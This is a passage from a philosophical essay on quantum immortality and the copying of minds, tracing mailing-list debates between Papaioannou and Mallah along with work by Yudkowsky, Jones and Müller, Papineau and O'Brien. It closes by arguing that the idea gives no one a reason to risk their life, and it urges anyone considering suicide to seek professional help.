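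The timing matters again when the person might die, because the relative rule leaves out branches with no survivor. Suppose a quantum coin sends a person to a red room or a green one, and a quantum device in the green room has a 99% chance of killing them. If the device acts after an hour, the person should expect each room with probability 1/2 and, if the room is green, should then expect to survive. If it acts before the person can see the room, the surviving branches have weights of 1/2 for red and 1/200 for green, so the chance of seeing red is 100/101.

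Both versions end with the same weights and differ only in the order of events. This example also goes beyond the 2005 posts, but it follows from the rule they state. Branch weight therefore can't fully solve the timing problem for Papaioannou's rule. The rule implies quantum immortality because it leaves out the fatal branches, and leaving them out also makes the answer depend on when death occurs.

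### Winning the lottery by making copies

If the number of copies affects what people should expect, they might improve their luck by copying themselves. Finney raised this possibility in a September 1997 message about someone who makes a thousand-to-one bet and arranges to be copied a million times overnight if it succeeds. He asked whether that person would wake up convinced of having won.

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) developed a similar puzzle about an upload who buys a ticket in a quantum lottery with odds of a billion to one. The upload suspends their program before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them all for ten seconds to see the result, and then merges them into one. If the ticket loses, a single copy wakes up.

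Papaioannou's stepwise rule gives Yudkowsky's upload about a 99.9% chance of waking up a winner. The upload is unconscious until the copies exist, so the copies are all immediate successors of the last moment before the draw. Their combined measure is a trillion times one billionth, or 1,000, compared with about 1 for the loser. If the winner woke up before the copying began, the upload would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the win, and later copying could not change that.

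Someone who has seen the win will still remember it after the copies merge, so the stepwise rule gives the same 99.9% at fifteen seconds as at five. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that one should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. This would violate the ordinary rule for combining probabilities, which Papaioannou's method follows. Papaioannou seems committed instead to accepting what Yudkowsky called "anthropic psychic powers", the ability to steer one's own future by temporarily using more computing power.

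Papaioannou could avoid this result by denying that identical copies add weight to an experience. But then the ten copies in Moscow would count as one, and the traveller's chance of waking there would be 50%, not the 90% that Papaioannou accepted. Yudkowsky also doubted that this would solve the problem, because the copies could each see a slightly different detail and forget it before they merged.

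Yudkowsky noted that quantum branching does not allow the trick, since splitting and merging both preserve total measure. No one had found a similar rule for computers, where the number of processors running a mind can go up or down. In a comment on the post, Dai raised a more practical case, asking whether you should spend the next hour making copies who will escape torture if you expect to be tortured at the end of it. Under Papaioannou's rule, each extra copy would make torture less likely from your point of view, though someone would still be tortured.

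### Whether the probabilities exist

All these calculations assume that there is a probability to find. In John Clark's thread *Superdeterminism in comics* (2019), Papaioannou attributed the apparent randomness of many worlds to the observer's inability to know which world they are in. This makes sense just after a split, when a copy has not yet looked around. But Papaioannou's rule is meant to determine what a person should expect before the split, when they can know everything that will happen to both copies. In the same thread, Marchal agreed that duplication produces apparent randomness, but said that it makes no sense to ask which branch one is on, because "We are always on many branches at once."

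The physicists Jones and Müller (2024) generalize this difficulty in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*. They claim that in some situations a physical theory cannot provide a joint probability distribution for what all the observers will see, and they call this Restriction A. The problem was already familiar from quantum thought experiments in which observers measure other observers. Jones and Müller argue that it also arises without quantum mechanics, when a machine duplicates people.

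In one of their examples, a machine inside a closed laboratory duplicates a woman called Freya, with one copy on the left of the room and the other on the right. A physicist outside who does not know about the duplication represents Freya's observation by a single random variable, which must have the value "left" or "right". But no such variable exists, because there are two Freyas and each makes an observation. The probability that "Freya" sees the right side is therefore undefined, not just unknown. Müller also uses this example in *Algorithmic idealism*, a 2026 talk.

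In their second example, one copy of Freya wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. The experimenter then erases both memories and merges the copies into one person. The final Freya has good reason to think that she is the person who came to the laboratory, but she cannot say that she was the Freya in the blue room or the one in the green room.

According to Müller, we usually predict what we will observe by locating ourselves in the world, modelling how the world will develop and reading off the probabilities for our own location. This method fails if even one person is duplicated, because the model then contains two later locations and nothing in it determines which one is theirs. Papaioannou's formula assigns probabilities to the two locations, but on this analysis the formula is an extra assumption that does not come from physics.

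This means that an outside observer could not settle the dispute between 1/2 and 1/100, though it does not make the formula wrong. Observers can agree on how many copies there are and what each one remembers without agreeing on what the original should have expected. Finney concluded from much the same facts that the question has no answer. Jones and Müller instead think science has yet to provide reliable predictions for such private experiments.

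## Whether losing copies is a kind of dying

If the number of copies doesn't affect what a person should expect, there seems to be little reason to mind losing a few. Mallah wrote the paper against quantum immortality because he thought people should mind a great deal. He argues that each pull of the quantum gun's trigger halves the total amount of the experimenter's consciousness, and that this is, for practical purposes, the same as a 50% chance of death.

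Mallah traces the opposite belief to a confusion between measure and "effective probability", which he defines as a ratio:

effective probability of an outcome = measure of minds that see it / measure of all minds

When nobody dies, the total measure stays constant, so a branch's measure and its effective probability rise and fall together. After the first pull of the trigger, the surviving branch still has a measure of 1/2, but it now has all of the experimenter's remaining measure, so the effective probability of being in it is 1. Mallah thinks believers in quantum immortality notice that this probability is 1 but overlook the half of the measure that was lost. The deaths don't help the survivors, because events in one branch do not physically affect another.

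### The argument from age

Mallah also has a general argument against immortality, which has four steps:

1. Someone choosing between two theories should treat an observation as likely in proportion to its measure under each theory, because most observers who follow this policy will be right.
2. If people live forever at full measure, the moments after a normal lifespan infinitely outweigh the moments within it, so the chance of finding oneself within it is zero.
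3. If people die in the usual way, 1,000-year-old versions of them have a tiny measure, and nearly all moments fall within a normal lifespan.
4. We find ourselves at ordinary ages, so we do not live forever at full measure.

In a later message, Mallah illustrated this with Bob, who wakes at 7:00 every morning and cannot remember his age until 7:05. Bob should guess his age by measure. If m(a) is his measure at age a, his expected age is

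∫ a·m(a) da / ∫ m(a) da

If Bob's measure at age a, m(a), never falls, his expected age has no limit. But if m(a) shrinks in proportion to e^(−a/40), for example, his expected age is 40, even though his measure never reaches zero.

That second case is the weak point of the argument. Many worlds guarantees a thin tail of very old survivors, and such a tail is compatible with our finding ourselves at ordinary ages. Mallah accepts that the tail exists but denies that it amounts to immortality. In the thread that Standish (2009) opened, Quentin Anciaux replied that a successor exists as long as the measure is above zero, and that nothing more is needed. Mallah answered that those experiences will be had by somebody, "but not by most of 'you'".

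Mallah assumed that the relative rule requires a person's measure to stay constant, and argued that this would be absurd. Shortly after the Big Bang, brains that had formed by chance already had a slight measure. Strange, disordered ones vastly outnumbered brains like ours, and if nobody's measure ever changed, they would still outnumber us. But relative measures are only shares of a person's total measure, so Papaioannou can use them while accepting that the total falls.

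### Four-year-olds and random sampling

Papaioannou first objected that, by Mallah's reasoning, an adult should be surprised not to be a child, because some people die between the ages of 4 and 30 and so there is more measure at 4. Mallah replied with a rough estimate. If 10% die between those ages, someone who knew only that they were either 4 or 30 should put the chance of being 30 at 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, so being 30 should not surprise them. Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood, and any cross-section of the population contains more adults than children and almost nobody who is extremely old.

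Standish had similarly objected that the argument implies we should be newborn babies. After Mallah's reply, he conceded that measure may decline so slowly over the first 80 years of life that the argument implies little about ages in that range. He admitted that his objection "may be overegged", but still rejected the absolute rule on which the argument depends.

Papaioannou's main reply, which does not depend on the objection about children, is that only moments that follow the present one can come next. If he had done something extremely risky as a child and survived, there would be far more of his childhood moments than of his adult ones, and a moment drawn at random would probably be from childhood. But he wrote that "random sampling of this sort is not how life works". He therefore could not jump back into childhood or turn into someone else with more measure.

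Mallah disliked the talk of sampling too, because under many-worlds nothing selects one future at random. There is therefore no uncertainty before an experiment about which future "you" will get. Depending on the definition, you become all of your future versions or none of them. That leaves the question of how much to care about each version, and Mallah thinks people should care in proportion to its measure.

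### Two machines and one clock

The experiment with the saved program shows the difference between these uses of measure. The first minute (A) runs on two machines and the second (B) on only one. Mallah considered an observer who has not looked at the clock and can tell only that it is close to 5:01, and who should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to its being before 5:01. Papaioannou's observer has seen that it is 5:00 and is certain of experiencing B next. Papaioannou added that this would still be true if the ratio of A to B were 10^100 to 1.

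Both are right, because they are answering different questions:

P(it is now A) = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3

P(B comes next, given that it is now A) = 1

If A ran on 10^100 machines, the observer who had not looked should be almost certain that it was A, but the other observer's forecast would stay the same. Neither answer settles whether losing running copies is bad.

Brent Meeker suggested that the two machines run two computations but produce only one "stream of consciousness". On that view, doubling the machines adds nothing, so the first observer should apparently bet at even odds. Mallah asked how Meeker would then explain the Born rule. Mallah held that we usually see high-weight outcomes because high-weight branches contain more consciousness.

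Meeker replied that the rule gives probabilities conditional on the present state, which physicists rescale after each measurement. Standish had made much the same point, that the rule does not specify the size of the state afterwards. In his last message on the subject, on 14 February, Mallah asked again why the rule works. His question was fair, because rescaling describes how physicists calculate but does not explain why people mostly see the outcomes with more weight.

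Papaioannou could not simply adopt Meeker's view, because he described the two machines as running two identical streams and had accepted in 2005 that ten copies in Moscow make waking there more likely.

### Two copies in the evening, one in the morning

The disagreement is over whether anything is lost when two copies of a person go to bed and only one wakes up. It goes back at least to 1998, when Mallah compared quantum suicide to having 100 copies of yourself and letting someone kill 50. Finney replied that if the copies were identical, you would still be alive.

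In 2009, Papaioannou imagined someone making extra copies of him in the morning and switching them off when he goes to sleep. Mallah seemed to be saying that Papaioannou might then not wake up, as if the extra copies had "sapped my life strength". Mallah answered that nobody could know that evening whether they were the original, and that only the original would be around the next day. Papaioannou replied that if he was one of the extra copies and the original survived, then he had survived.

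In the later message, Mallah explained that this chance of dying depends on defining a person by a chain of causes. He did not think the definition mattered. What mattered was whether the person should be unhappy about the arrangement, which he called a culling. To answer that, he valued a life as

U = MQ

where M is the person's measure and Q is their quality of life. A teleporter that destroys one body and builds an identical one elsewhere changes neither, so Mallah considered it a fair trade. A culling halves M and leaves Q alone, so it destroys half the value.

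Under the formula, having extra copies is not a danger in itself. Suppose Q is 1 and we add up two days of life. A person who is never copied has 1 + 1 = 2. With a copy that exists only on the first day, the total is 2 + 1 = 3, and with a copy that lives through both days, it is 2 + 2 = 4. Culling the copy is worse than letting it live, but having a copy for one day is better than never having one.

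Papaioannou denied that culling a person's copies necessarily harms that person. He said he would not worry if the copies were in "perfect lockstep", all having exactly the same experiences, because if one of them survived, he would survive. The survivor would remember everything that any of them had experienced, so no memory or plan would be lost.

Mallah admitted that no utility function is correct or incorrect, since it depends on what a person wants. But he argued that people do want more measure, and tested this by asking whether they would rather relive exactly the same moments or die. A person might choose to relive them only because they dread having no further experience. A better test would be to ask what people would pay for a synchronised double whose thoughts never differed from their own. Many would probably pay nothing, and for them Papaioannou's view of the culling is more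 natural.

### Copies that have led different lives

Mallah tested the idea with Will Riker, a *Star Trek* character duplicated by a transporter accident. One Riker returns to the ship, and the other, later known as Tom, is stranded on a planet. In Mallah's telling, they marry different women and support opposing causes. Killing Will would plainly be wrong even though Tom would still be alive. Mallah held that there were two people from the start, before either had opened his eyes.

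Papaioannou's last message in the thread came before this example, so we can only infer his answer. Tom remembers nothing of Will's marriage, so he cannot be Will's successor, and killing Will would end a life that Tom does not continue. Papaioannou can therefore agree with Mallah about this killing.

A death soon after the accident is harder to classify. If Will died after one minute, Tom would lack only Will's memories of that minute, and on Papaioannou's view this looks more like slight amnesia than death. The loss would be greater the further their lives had diverged, with no definite point at which it became a death.

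Many worlds creates a more serious problem. Even after the two have diverged, Will has successors in rare branches where the killer fails, and so does every other murder victim. Under Papaioannou's rule, they should all expect to survive. To explain why killing them is wrong, he would need to care about the lives that end in the other branches, which brings back something like Mallah's measure.

In another of Mallah's examples, an alien scans a person on Earth and builds a copy on a distant planet. Mallah thought it obvious that this does not take away half of the original's consciousness. Papaioannou could agree, since he did not think the number of copies affects how anyone feels. But his rule gives the person, just before the scan, a 50% chance of finding themselves on the alien planet. The chance would be the same even if the alien waited a century to build the copy, so what the person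 should expect today would depend on a decision made long after their death. The example is a real difficulty for Papaioannou's rule about expectation, but it does not show that losing a synchronised copy is bad.

### Whether an empty branch counts

Philosophers have debated the same choice without machines or copies. You can spend an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of killing you, or refuse and risk a painful but not life-threatening punishment. Peter J. Lewis (not David Lewis) argued that the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many worlds, implies that you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed. Papineau responds to this argument in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*.

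The answer depends on whether you count every branch or only those in which you have a successor. Suppose, using invented values, that coming out unharmed is worth 1, death is worth 0, and refusing carries a 30% risk of a punishment that reduces the value to 0.5. Refusing is then worth 0.85. Getting into the box is worth 1 if you count only the branches in which you have a successor, and 0.5 if you count every branch.

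Papineau saw no reason to leave out the fatal branch. People can care about things they will never experience, such as whether a secret garden flourishes after their death. If future experiences are valuable, an outcome without them is worse. He allowed that there would be no fatal branch to count if reality divided into branches only where there were minds to experience them, but Peter Lewis's argument does not assume this.

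*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that an immortalist can still care about gardens and grieving relatives. Only benefits that come from one's own experience require a successor. O'Brien argues that a many-worlds believer can prove the immortalist wrong only by accepting either that a hidden fact determines which future person is really you, or that it is irrational to disregard branches in which you do not exist, whatever you want. Believers who want nothing in their theory beyond the quantum state will dislike both claims.

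Mallah avoids both drawbacks because he claims only that people in fact want more measure. His dispute with Papaioannou is therefore about what people value, and O'Brien thinks the wider debate is ultimately about that too.

To break the tie, O'Brien imagines fusion reactors that have run for twenty years even though, according to well-established physics, they should have destroyed the world within minutes. O'Brien expects the survivors to stop worrying and become immortalists. They may well react that way, but this is weak support for immortalism, because people can get used to a danger without being right to ignore it.

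O'Brien also considers whether surviving the quantum gun would be evidence for many worlds. Papineau thinks it would not, because many worlds guarantees that someone will survive but not that the survivor will be you. O'Brien objects that this again relies on a hidden fact about who you are. Papineau's argument also resembles an objection to using a multiverse to explain why the laws of physics permit life, and many supporters of many worlds accept that explanation.

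Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion by counting people instead. If 200 out of 10 billion people try the experiment, about 100 survive, whether there is one world or many. Survivors are equally rare on both theories, so finding that you survived favours neither. This argument avoids O'Brien's objection about identity, but it depends on the absolute rule. Bevers (2011) argues in *Can Many-Worlds Survive a Quantum Doomsday* that if many worlds predicted something different here, the Born rule could not hold generally in that theory.

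### Survival with injury

Even for someone who accepts quantum immortality, survival need not mean escape. Suppose an accident has a weight of 0.90 for death, 0.09 for survival with serious injury and 0.01 for survival unharmed. Leaving out the fatal branches gives

P(injured, given survival) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%

If the same thing happened again, with the same weights and no recovery from earlier injuries, only 1% of the surviving weight would belong to people still unharmed.

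Quantum immortality gives nobody a reason to risk their life. Its premises are contested, and Turchin notes that most scientists who have written about it have tried to disprove it. If it is true, it predicts injury as well as rescue, and in this example injury is nine times as likely. The person's family and friends would also grieve in branches with 90% of the weight. Turchin, who takes the idea seriously, calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.
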